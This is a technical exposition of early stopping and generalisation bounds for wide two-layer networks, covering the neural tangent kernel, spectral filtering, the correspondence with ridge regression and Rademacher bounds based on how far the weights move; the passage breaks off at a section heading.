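# Early stopping and generalisation in wide two-layer neural networks: risk bounds that depend on training time

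## What is being bounded, and for which networks?

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before it fits the training data as closely as it could. In everyday use it is a rule of thumb: engineers set some data aside and stop when the model's error on that data starts to rise. For very wide neural networks with a single hidden layer, there are also theorems that bound how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data. The bound grows with training time, and some of the theorems also give a time at which to stop.

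Early stopping was analysed for kernel methods, a classical family of predictors, before it was analysed for networks. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) treated it as a form of regularisation, meaning a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their rule computes the stopping time from the training data alone, and they proved that for several kinds of kernel the resulting error shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow. Much of this carries over to networks because a wide enough network trains almost like a kernel method.

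### The network and its training

The data are n examples (x_i, y_i). Each input x_i is a vector of d numbers, each label y_i is a single number, and the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The network computes

f(x) = M^(−1/2) Σ a_m σ(b_m·x), with the sum running over m = 1, …, M.

Each of the M hidden neurons takes the dot product of the input with its own weight vector b_m, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_m. A common activation is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). Without constant offsets (biases), which some papers add, the network has M(d + 1) parameters. The factor M^(−1/2) keeps the output at a moderate size whatever the width, because a sum of M independent random terms with mean zero typically has size of order √M.

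Training starts from random weights. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, draw the entries of each b_m from a normal distribution and set each a_m to +1 or −1 at random. The untrained network therefore computes a random function, which they keep small by starting with small weights. Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, remove this random function with a symmetric initialisation. They draw half of the weight vectors, copy them to the other half, and give the originals the output weight +τ and the copies −τ. Each neuron cancels its copy, so the initial output is zero at every input. The cancellation ends with the first training step, because the opposite output weights push the two weight vectors in opposite directions. The symmetric initialisation simplifies the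 proofs and does not change the kernel that the network approaches as M grows.

Gradient descent then lowers half the mean squared error on the training set,

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

where θ stands for all the trainable weights. Each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), with η the step size, and uses all n examples. There is no penalty on large weights, so the only protection against overfitting that the user controls during training is the decision when to stop.

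The papers differ in the activation function they use and the parameters they train. Arora and colleagues use the ReLU and train only the hidden weights b_m. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, also fix the output weights, but their proof needs a smooth activation and does not extend easily to the ReLU. Nguyen and Mücke also assume a smooth activation, but train both layers and the biases. More recently, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, train two-layer ReLU networks with early stopping to solve the regressions inside a larger optimisation problem. "Overparameterized" in their title means that a network has more parameters than training examples.

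### How to count training time

When the step size η is small, halving it and doubling the number of steps k leaves the network with nearly the same parameters. Training time is therefore measured by the product t = ηk. As η goes to zero, gradient descent approaches a continuous-time process called gradient flow, for which El Khoury and colleagues state their bounds.

The formula for training time depends on whether a paper sums or averages the squared errors over the training set. Arora and colleagues sum them, which makes every gradient n times larger than with the average used here. A step of size s in their paper therefore moves the weights as far as a step of size ns here, so the training time after k steps is t = nsk for papers that sum the loss. With n = 1,000, s = 0.001 and 500 steps, t is 500. Leaving out n would give 0.5 and misplace the stopping time by a factor of a thousand.

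### Risk, gap and excess risk

In most of the theorems about early stopping the labels contain noise. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, write the standard model as

y = f*(x) + ε,

where ε has mean zero and variance σ² at every input. The function f* is the regression function, the average label at x. It is the best prediction anyone could make from x.

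The population risk of a predictor f is its expected squared error on a fresh example, E(f(x) − y)². The empirical risk is its average squared error on the n training examples. Several papers include a factor of ½ in both, which changes only the constants. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk.

Substituting the noise model into the population risk and expanding the square gives

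population risk = E(f(x) − f*(x))² + σ².

The cross term vanishes because ε on a fresh example has mean zero for every x. So no predictor can have a risk below σ², and f* attains that value. The excess risk is the risk minus σ², which equals the mean squared distance between f and f*.

A small gap does not imply a small risk. Suppose that f* has a mean square of 1 and that σ² = 0.25. An untrained network with the symmetric initialisation outputs zero everywhere, so both its risks are 1.25, apart from chance variation in the training sample. The other two rows below use invented but plausible figures.

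| Network | Empirical risk | Population risk | Generalisation gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, output always 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stopped partway | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Trained until it fits every label | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The untrained network has a perfect gap and the worst risk of the three. It generalises flawlessly because it has learned nothing. The network that fits every label has the largest gap by far, yet it predicts new labels much better than the untrained one. The columns obey a simple identity:

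excess risk = generalisation gap + empirical risk − σ².

A bound on the gap is thus only part of a bound on the excess risk, as Richards and Kuzborskij point out about their own gap bound. The other part is a guarantee that gradient descent reduces the empirical risk. More training lowers the empirical risk but usually widens the gap, so both parts must use the same t.

### Why counting parameters does not work

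Bounding the gap would be easy if the predictor did not depend on the data used to test it. If we test a fixed classifier on m fresh examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.043. Such a test measures how well a trained network generalises but does not explain why.

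The same inequality does not help when the error is measured on the training examples. It guarantees that few data sets are misleading about any one classifier, but training picks the classifier after seeing the data and could pick one that those data are misleading about (Nagarajan, 2021, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*). The classical solution is uniform convergence, a bound that holds at once for every function the model could represent. The bound is looser when that collection of functions is richer. In its simplest form, for a model with p parameters, the gap in error rate is at most of order √(p/n).

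A network with d = 10 inputs and M = 10,000 neurons has p = 110,000 parameters. With n = 1,000 training examples, √(p/n) is about 10.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous because it holds for every network. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 11 million examples, and doubling the width would double that number.

More careful measures of richness still give large bounds for wide networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which a class of functions can assign labels in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that for ReLU networks it can grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. For two-layer networks, *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives √(M/n) as the order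 of the classical bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random signs on the training inputs, and wide networks match them very well. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels, and Arora and colleagues reproduced this. Any bound that covers everything such a network can represent must cover these memorising solutions, so it cannot be small.

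Arora and colleagues ran gradient descent on pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, with either the true labels or random ones. The loss fell much faster with the true labels. Networks can therefore memorise noise, but it takes them longer, so a bound that covers only the functions gradient descent reaches within time t can exclude much of this memorisation. Such a bound may also avoid growing with M, since a wider network need not move further from its starting point.

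Restricting the class does not guarantee a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed overparameterised classifiers, some linear and some neural networks, that gradient descent trains to a test error below a small number ε. Even when they applied uniform convergence only to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap was larger than 1 − ε. Their examples do not rule out useful bounds in other settings, and such bounds exist for wide networks at limited t. But they are a reason to want a method of proof that avoids uniform convergence, such as algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes.

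### Label noise and the U-shaped risk

Under the noise model, each training label carries its own random error ε_i. Interpolation, meaning fitting every training label exactly, includes fitting these errors, which have no bearing on new examples. In the usual picture of training, the network first learns the broad pattern of f*, and both risks fall. Later it fits the individual errors, so the empirical risk keeps falling while the population risk rises. The population risk is therefore U-shaped in t, as in the population-risk column of the table, and the best time to stop is at its minimum. The theorems about noisy labels address how that time depends on n and f*.

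The argument loses its force when σ² = 0, and some of the best-known results concern this case. The bound of Arora and colleagues is for networks trained to zero training error on noiseless labels, and Richards and Kuzborskij note that it becomes vacuous when the labels are noisy.

The U-shape is a hypothesis, and recent evidence puts it in doubt for some models. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on data in which a fifth of the images had random labels. Late training harmed the smaller and shallower networks, but the larger and deeper convolutional ones barely deteriorated, even after fitting all the random labels. They also solved a kernel model exactly and found that test error is lowest at a finite time for some kernels and at interpolation for others. Their label noise replaces labels at random instead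 of adding an error, and their kernel model gives little evidence about two-layer networks of moderate width. Still, noisy labels alone do not prove that the risk must eventually rise.

### Kernels and the functions they favour

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x). Training sets the weights α_i but does not change the kernel.

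The kernel matrix collects the scores between all pairs of training inputs. When the loss is averaged, it is convenient to use the entries K(x_i, x_j)/n, as Nguyen and Mücke do in both papers. Papers that sum the loss usually leave out the 1/n, which makes their eigenvalues n times larger. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values across the training examples that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues are never negative if the kernel is valid.

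An example with two training inputs shows what the eigenvalues mean. Suppose each input has similarity 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. The kernel matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.9, for the pattern (1, 1) in which both examples have the same label, and 0.1, for the pattern (1, −1) in which two similar inputs have opposite labels. Gradient descent fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. Random label errors spread over all the patterns, including those it fits slowly, which is the usual explanation of early stopping.

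The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, is the space of functions that the kernel can build: all weighted sums of the functions K(z, ·), for any points z, together with their limits. It comes with a norm, written ‖f‖, that is large for functions that the kernel finds hard to represent. The defining property of the space is that the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with K(x, ·). It follows that

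|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)).

So a function with a small norm cannot take very different values at inputs that are similar under the kernel. In the example, the square root is about 0.63. A function equal to 1 at one input and −1 at the other must have a squared norm of at least 10, while a function equal to 1 at both can have a squared norm of about 1.1.

Many of the theorems assume that f* lies in the RKHS of the network's kernel, so that ‖f*‖ is finite. This is an assumption about the problem, so training cannot make it true. When f* lies outside the space, Nguyen and Mücke (2023) can still prove fast rates in some cases, but they need a wider network.

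## Why does a very wide network train like a fixed kernel method?

The kernel of a kernel method stays fixed during training, but gradient descent changes the weights inside a network's neurons, so the network's kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, could change too. In a very wide network it hardly changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. For a network with one hidden layer, comparing the sizes of a few terms shows why.

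### Small moves that add up

The gradient of the training loss with respect to one hidden weight vector is

∂L/∂b_m = M^(−1/2) · (a_m/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) σ′(b_m·x_i) x_i,

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation and the sum runs over the training examples. Apart from the factor M^(−1/2), nothing in this expression grows or shrinks with the width. Take a ReLU network with inputs of length 1, output weights of ±1 and training errors of average size at most 1. In training time t = 1, no weight vector can move further than M^(−1/2), which is 0.01 for M = 10,000. If its entries started as standard normal numbers with d = 10, its initial length was about 3.

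To first order, the move Δb_m changes the output at an input x by M^(−1/2) a_m σ′(b_m·x)(x·Δb_m), which is at most 0.0001. These changes do not cancel across the 10,000 neurons, because each contains one factor of a_m from the gradient and another from the output, and a_m² is positive whatever the sign of a_m. Each training example therefore pushes the output at x in the same direction through every neuron that is active on both inputs. Together the neurons can change the output by about 1, the size of a typical label.

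This remains true with longer training, because the errors shrink as the weights move. Arora and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network no weight vector ever moves further than 4e/(λ_min √M), where e is the root-mean-square error of the untrained network and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. This bound assumes the loss is averaged over the examples.

### The linear model and its kernel

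Since the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the weights θ. The right-hand side is linear in θ but still nonlinear in the input x. For a smooth activation, each neuron contributes about M^(−1/2) · (M^(−1/2))² = M^(−3/2) to the omitted terms, so the M neurons together contribute about M^(−1/2). With 10,000 neurons, the first-order change is about 1 and the omitted terms total about 0.01.

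The ReLU needs a different argument, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A neuron's slope on input x_i changes only if b_m·x_i changes sign. If x_i has unit length and the weight vector moves by at most R, the sign can change only if b_m·x_i started within R of zero. For standard normal initial weights, this has probability below 0.8R, so with R = 0.01 fewer than one neuron in a hundred changes its slope on a given input.

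A model that is linear in its weights is a kernel method whose features are the gradients at initialisation. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), is the inner product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). When gradient descent trains both layers and there are no biases, the formula in Nguyen and Mücke reduces to

K_M(x, x′) = (1/M) Σ σ(b_m·x) σ(b_m·x′) + (x·x′/M) Σ a_m² σ′(b_m·x) σ′(b_m·x′).

The first sum comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden ones. Both are averages over randomly drawn neurons, so as M grows they settle at their expected values:

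K(x, x′) = E[σ(b·x) σ(b·x′)] + τ² (x·x′) E[σ′(b·x) σ′(b·x′)],

where b is a random initial weight vector and every output weight starts at +τ or −τ. The limit depends on the activation and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the particular draw.

Arora and colleagues train only the hidden layer, so for their ReLU network the first term disappears and τ² is 1. The slope σ′(b·x) is 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 otherwise, so the remaining expectation is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Two inputs at an angle φ share a fraction (π − φ)/(2π) of the neurons. For inputs of length 1, cos φ equals x·x′, and therefore

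K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

The limiting kernel is 1/2 for an input paired with itself, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart, and 0 for inputs at right angles. At finite width, the initial kernel only approximates these values. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 neurons, it is within 0.014 of the limit with probability 95% for any one pair of inputs.

### What k steps leave unfitted

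From here on, K without arguments stands for the n × n matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j)/n. Let r_k be the vector of the n training errors f(x_i) − y_i after k steps. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by

−(η/n) Σ_j (r_k)_j ∇f(x_j).

In the linear model, the output at x_i changes by the inner product of this move with ∇f(x_i), which is −η times the i-th entry of K r_k. So

r_(k+1) = r_k − ηK r_k = (I − ηK) r_k.

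A network whose initial output is zero starts with errors r_0 = −y, where y is the vector of labels. After k steps its errors are

r_k = −(I − ηK)^k y.

Arora and colleagues proved that the real network's errors have the overall size this formula gives, to within a chosen tolerance, if the network is wide enough and its initial weights are small enough. They use a summed loss, which leaves the product ηK unchanged.

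The eigenvectors of K split this into n separate processes. Let v be an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ. The part of the labels that lies along v is v·y, and each step multiplies the unfitted part by 1 − ηλ. After k steps gradient descent has fitted the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k ≈ 1 − e^(−λt),

where the approximation holds for small ηλ. This fraction is the spectral filter. Suppose that K has three eigenvalues, 1, 0.1 and 0.001. The table gives the fraction of the labels fitted along each eigenvector.

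| Eigenvalue λ | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

At time t, the direction with eigenvalue λ = 1/t is 63% fitted. Directions with eigenvalues well above 1/t are almost fully fitted, and those well below it are fitted only to a fraction of about λt. This threshold falls as training continues.

The same calculation gives the prediction at a new input as a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x_i, x), where a label component along v enters the weights multiplied by (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. This factor is close to 1/λ in directions the network has nearly finished fitting and close to t in directions it has barely started to fit, and it never exceeds t. For λ = 0.001, it is about 10 at t = 10 and 632 at t = 1000, and it approaches 1,000 as training continues. Random label errors have a component in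 this direction, as in any other, so stopping early limits how strongly the predictor can respond to them. It also limits the response to the true signal in that direction by the same factor.

### Why 1/t acts like a ridge penalty

Ridge regression, the standard way to regularise a kernel method, minimises the mean squared error plus μ‖f‖², where the user chooses the penalty μ. It fits a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With μ = 1/t, this fraction is one half when λ = 1/t, 91% when λ is ten times larger and 9% when λ is ten times smaller. Early stopping at time t fits over 99.9% and 9.5% in the last two cases. Both methods have a cut-off around λ = 1/t, but it is sharper for early stopping.

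*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) makes the correspondence exact for linear regression, which includes the linearised network when its gradients are used as inputs. The predictor that gradient flow reaches at time t also minimises a squared error with a separate penalty for each eigenvector, λ/(e^(λt) − 1), where λ is the eigenvalue. This penalty is almost exactly 1/t when λ is far below 1/t, and almost zero when λ is far above it. Stopping at time t therefore amounts to a ridge penalty of 1/t on the directions that training has not yet fitted, and almost no penalty on the others.

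They also proved that the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. The factor comes from comparing the two filters. The fraction of the signal that gradient flow misses, e^(−λt), is never larger than the fraction that ridge misses, 1/(1 + λt). Gradient flow can fit more noise than ridge, but by a factor of at most about 1.3, which is squared in the risk to give 1.69. The theorem makes no assumption about the inputs, so it covers NTK features. Risk here means the error in the fitted coefficients or in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, they proved the bound only on average over randomly drawn true coefficients.

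Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that on every linear regression problem in their class, gradient descent has an excess risk within a constant factor of ridge regression with the matching penalty. On some of these problems, ridge is worse than gradient descent by a factor that is a power of n, even with the best possible penalty. The filters suggest a reason. In a direction where λt = 100, ridge with the matching penalty still misses about 1% of the signal, while gradient descent misses only a fraction e^(−100). Ridge can recover more only by lowering its penalty in every direction, which lets in noise. The proof assumes inputs whose components become independent after rescaling, a condition that the gradient features of a network will not generally satisfy, so for networks the comparison is only a guide.

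A constant factor can still matter. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds settings in high-dimensional linear models where ridge with the best penalty is nearly as accurate as any method could be, while gradient descent with the best stopping time is not. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, whose result ignores constants. Ali and colleagues show that gradient descent's error is at most 22% higher than ridge's when both methods are optimally tuned and the true coefficients have no preferred direction.

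### Why random labels take longer to fit

In 2019 Arora and colleagues used the spectral filter to explain why the loss in their MNIST and CIFAR runs fell faster with true labels than with random ones. Each run used 10,000 training images from two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. They computed the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and measured how much of the true and random labels lay along each one. The eigenvalues fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits first, while the random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors.

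Labels spread evenly across the eigenvectors of K take a long time to fit because the average eigenvalue is small. For unit inputs the ReLU kernel gives K(x, x) = 1/2, so the n eigenvalues of K add up to 1/2 and average 1/(2n). With 10,000 images the average is 0.00005, and a direction with that eigenvalue needs a training time of about 20,000. For labels that are +1 or −1 at random, the share of the initial loss left at time t is therefore at least e^(−t/n) on average. The experiment used a step size of 0.001 on a summed loss, which is equivalent to 10 on an averaged loss, so 100 steps correspond to t = 1,000. By the formula, at least 90% of the loss on random labels remains at that point on average.

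In a harsher test, Arora and colleagues built a third set of labels from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The theory predicts the slowest possible training for these labels, and training was extremely slow.

The evidence supports the ordering of the three kinds of labels but not the exact formula, whose proof requires a width far beyond 10,000 at this n. It also addresses why training speeds differ, which was the question in 2019. Since then, researchers have worked more on how long the linear description stays accurate and which step sizes it allows.

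### How long the description lasts

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bounded the distance between a two-layer network and its linearisation at any training time, with both layers trained. The distance is measured over random initialisations, at one test input at a time. The squared distance is of order log(M)/M, so the distance shrinks roughly like M^(−1/2), in line with the estimate above. The bound stays small for training times that grow as a power of the width, but not for arbitrarily long training, and it loosens as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue shrinks. The proof covers smooth, bounded activations, and they conjecture that the ReLU behaves the same way.

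Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, obtained a distance of order M^(−1/2), up to logarithms, that holds for all training times at once. Their theorem covers losses that meet a curvature condition, as squared error does. The bound of Mosig García and colleagues depends on time because it includes a small set of unlucky initialisations, which Plenk and colleagues leave out. The choice of loss matters more than this difference, because with the cross-entropy loss usual in classification and labels that give one class probability 1, the outputs must grow without limit to fit the data, and the weights eventually leave the neighbourhood where the linear model is accurate. Plenk and colleagues restore the linear description by penalising distance from the initial weights, or by giving every class a positive probability in the labels.

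The kernel regime is also called the "lazy" regime, but St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the implication that the hidden layer learns nothing. They trained ReLU networks on text and recorded how far the last hidden layer had moved from its initial values. With 10,000 neurons per layer, the largest change in any single neuron was about 0.1, but the change in the layer as a whole had length 4.9. With 30,000 neurons, that length was 10.6. Many small changes again add up to a large one, and whether this counts as learning features depends partly on the definition. In a network with one hidden layer, the activations together have a length of order √M, so a total change of order 1 is still small beside them. The paper's theoretical argument that features change needs at least two hidden layers.

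### Step sizes and the edge of stability

The step size must also be small enough that the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. This requires η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K. In the example with three eigenvalues, λ_max = 1, so a step size of 2.5 would multiply the error in the first direction by −1.5 at every step, and the linear model would diverge.

A real network need not diverge when the learning rate is just above the threshold 2/λ_max. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) reports that the loss first rises and then falls to zero, while the kernel shrinks by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. The paper calls this the catapult effect. It takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width, so the usual infinite-width limit, which holds the number of steps fixed, does not capture it. According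 to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the change in behaviour at 2/λ_max becomes sharper in wider networks.

A step size that is stable at the start can also become unstable later. The sharpness of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, and for the squared loss it nearly equals λ_max. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. The sharpness rises less in wider networks, as the theory of the kernel regime suggests.

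Jiang, Cohen and Li also tracked the eigenvectors in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With larger step sizes, the final kernel's top eigenvectors were better aligned with the labels, and most of the improvement came in the short periods when the sharpness was falling. A filter computed from the initial kernel would give wrong predictions for such a run, because the kernel adapts to the labels and makes them easier to fit than at the start.

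The edge of stability can appear even when training barely changes the weights in relative terms. In *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022), it appeared in networks with 1,000 to 8,000 neurons per layer whose initial weights were ten times the usual size, which kept the relative changes small. The linear description requires the gradients to stay nearly constant, and a small relative change in the weights does not guarantee this.

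*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) is the most direct recent test of training time as a measure. Lee and Lee trained one small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with ten variants of gradient descent, most of them using momentum, and with step sizes spanning seven orders of magnitude. For small steps, the curves of loss and sharpness against step size times number of steps almost coincided, once corrected for the extra speed from momentum. At large steps the curves separated, and the sharpness settled at a value inversely proportional to the step size. A convolutional network and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

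This is good evidence for measuring training time as t = ηk when steps are small. It is weaker evidence for a fixed kernel, because the sharpness fell and then rose along the shared curves, whereas a fixed kernel would have kept it nearly constant. A network can follow gradient flow closely even while its kernel changes.

*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) notes that convergence proofs for small step sizes typically assume a kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalues, and that they do not naturally explain which of the many solutions gradient descent picks. The risk bounds for early stopping mostly use step sizes below the threshold. Nguyen and Mücke, for example, require a step size smaller than the reciprocal of an upper bound on K_M(x, x). No eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix can exceed that bound, so ηλ starts below 1 in every direction. Their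 proof also requires the network to be wide enough to stay near its linearisation until training stops.

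## How does the distance the weights travel bound the gap?

Uniform convergence can give a useful bound on the generalisation gap if it covers only networks whose weights have moved a total distance of at most R from their starting values. The argument first bounds the gap in terms of R, then bounds R in terms of the training time t.

### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity is the measure of richness that suits this argument. Toss a fair coin for each training input to get a sign s_i of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with these signs. The complexity is the average score of the best function,

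Rad(F) = (1/n) E max Σ s_i f(x_i),

where the maximum runs over the functions f in F. A class with a single function scores 0 on average, because fixed outputs cannot anticipate coin tosses. The class of all functions with values ±1 scores 1.

The standard theorem, which Arora and colleagues use, concerns losses between 0 and c that are ρ-Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the prediction changes the loss by at most ρ times as much. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every f in F satisfies

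generalisation gap ≤ 2ρ Rad(F) + 3c √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so we can decide each swap by a coin toss. The difference between the two average losses then becomes a sum of terms with random signs, and each sample contributes one Rademacher complexity. The last term in the bound accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and it is 0.13 for n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1.

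Only the loss that measures performance has to be Lipschitz, so the network can still train on squared error. If the bound is to cover squared error itself, ρ depends on the size of the errors, because the slope of (f − y)² is 2|f − y|. If no prediction misses its label by more than 2, then ρ = 4. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, measure performance by absolute error to avoid this factor. They study linear models, where the gap term grows during training while the training loss falls, and derive a stopping rule from the sum of the two.

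### A ball around the initial weights

Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialisation. With the symmetric initialisation, the linearised network computes φ(x)·Δ, where Δ is the total change in the weights. Let F contain all such functions with ‖Δ‖ ≤ R. For given signs, the best Δ points along the vector Σ s_i φ(x_i), and its score is R times the length of that vector. The average squared length is Σ K(x_i, x_i), because the cross terms between different examples average to zero. Therefore

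Rad(F) ≤ (R/n) √(Σ K(x_i, x_i)).

For a ReLU network with inputs of length 1 and only the hidden layer trained, K(x, x) = 1/2 and the complexity bound is R/√(2n), which does not depend on the width. With n = 1,000 and R = 1, it is 0.022, which adds 0.045 to the bound on the gap for a 1-Lipschitz loss. Counting the parameters of a network with 10,000 neurons and 10 inputs gave 10.5 at the same n.

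The real network is not exactly linear, and the correction is not always small. Arora and colleagues proved a complexity bound for the actual ReLU network that adds terms for neurons whose slope changes during training. Suppose there are M = 10,000 neurons with standard normal initial weights, and each neuron may move by up to 0.01, so R = 1. At 95% confidence the added terms are about 0.047, twice the main term. They shrink like M^(−1/2), so with a million neurons they are about 0.005.

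The theorem also requires a function class chosen before seeing the data, but the distance the weights travel depends on the labels. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, and to split the failure probability δ among them, which adds only a logarithmic term.

The ball can also take a different shape. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the Euclidean distance with the path norm, which adds up the distance each neuron moves times the size of its output weight. In the notation used here it is

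M^(−1/2) Σ |a_m| ‖Δb_m‖.

With output weights of ±1, the path norm never exceeds R. It equals R if all neurons move equally far, and it is √M times smaller if only one neuron moves. The gain over R should therefore be modest in the kernel regime, where the movement is spread over many neurons, but it can be large outside that regime. Many earlier bounds based on distance from initialisation grew like √M, whereas the new one depends on the width only through a logarithm, apart from a term for the untrained features. That term appears because the output weights may vary too, and it does not grow with M under the common Kaiming initialisation, which uses smaller weights in wider networks.

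Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, with widths from 64 to 262,144 neurons, and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with widths from 64 to 131,072. Their bound stayed below 1 even for highly overparameterised networks and was consistently smaller than the earlier bounds they compared it with. These experiments test the distance argument on classification, but they measure the distance after training, so they don't show how to predict how far a network will have travelled by time t.

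### How far the weights can travel in time t

Two facts about gradient flow limit the distance for any network. *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (2022) uses both in a proof of convergence. The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖, and the training loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². The distance from the start is at most the length of the path, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

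‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ ∫ ‖∇L‖ ds ≤ √t · √(∫ ‖∇L‖² ds) = √(t (L(θ₀) − L(θ_t))) ≤ √(t L(θ₀)).

The weights can move far in a given time only if the loss falls a lot, and the loss can fall by at most its initial value. Gradient descent with a small enough step size satisfies the same bound with an extra factor of at most √2.

Using this distance as the radius of the ball in the complexity term gives a bound on the gap of order √(t/n). Suppose again that the labels have mean square 1.25, so L(θ₀) = 0.625 because the loss includes a factor of ½. For a 1-Lipschitz loss and the ReLU kernel, the complexity part of the bound is √(1.25 t/n). With n = 1,000, it is 0.35 at t = 100 and reaches 1, where it becomes vacuous, at t = 800.

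The distance bound holds for any network, but the step from distance to complexity used the linearised model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, remove that restriction by using a different kernel. Their "loss path kernel" for two examples is the inner product of the examples' loss gradients at the current weights, integrated over training up to time t. The loss on an example at time t is its initial loss minus the average of this kernel between it and the training examples. In the classical formula for kernel methods, the squared norm is then ∫ ‖∇L‖² ds, which equals the fall in training loss. If no example's loss gradient is ever longer than G, the formula gives a complexity of at most G√(t (L(θ₀) − L(θ_t))/n). This is again the √(t/n) rate, and the network need not be wide.

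The difficulty is that this kernel depends on the training set. Chen and colleagues address this by proving that two training sets give similar kernels. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, their limit on the difference grows exponentially with t, so it is small only for training times of order log n. They also computed the leading term of their bound for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it tracked the true gap well. This match is encouraging, but the proof does not support it at realistic training times.

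### The exact distance in the kernel regime

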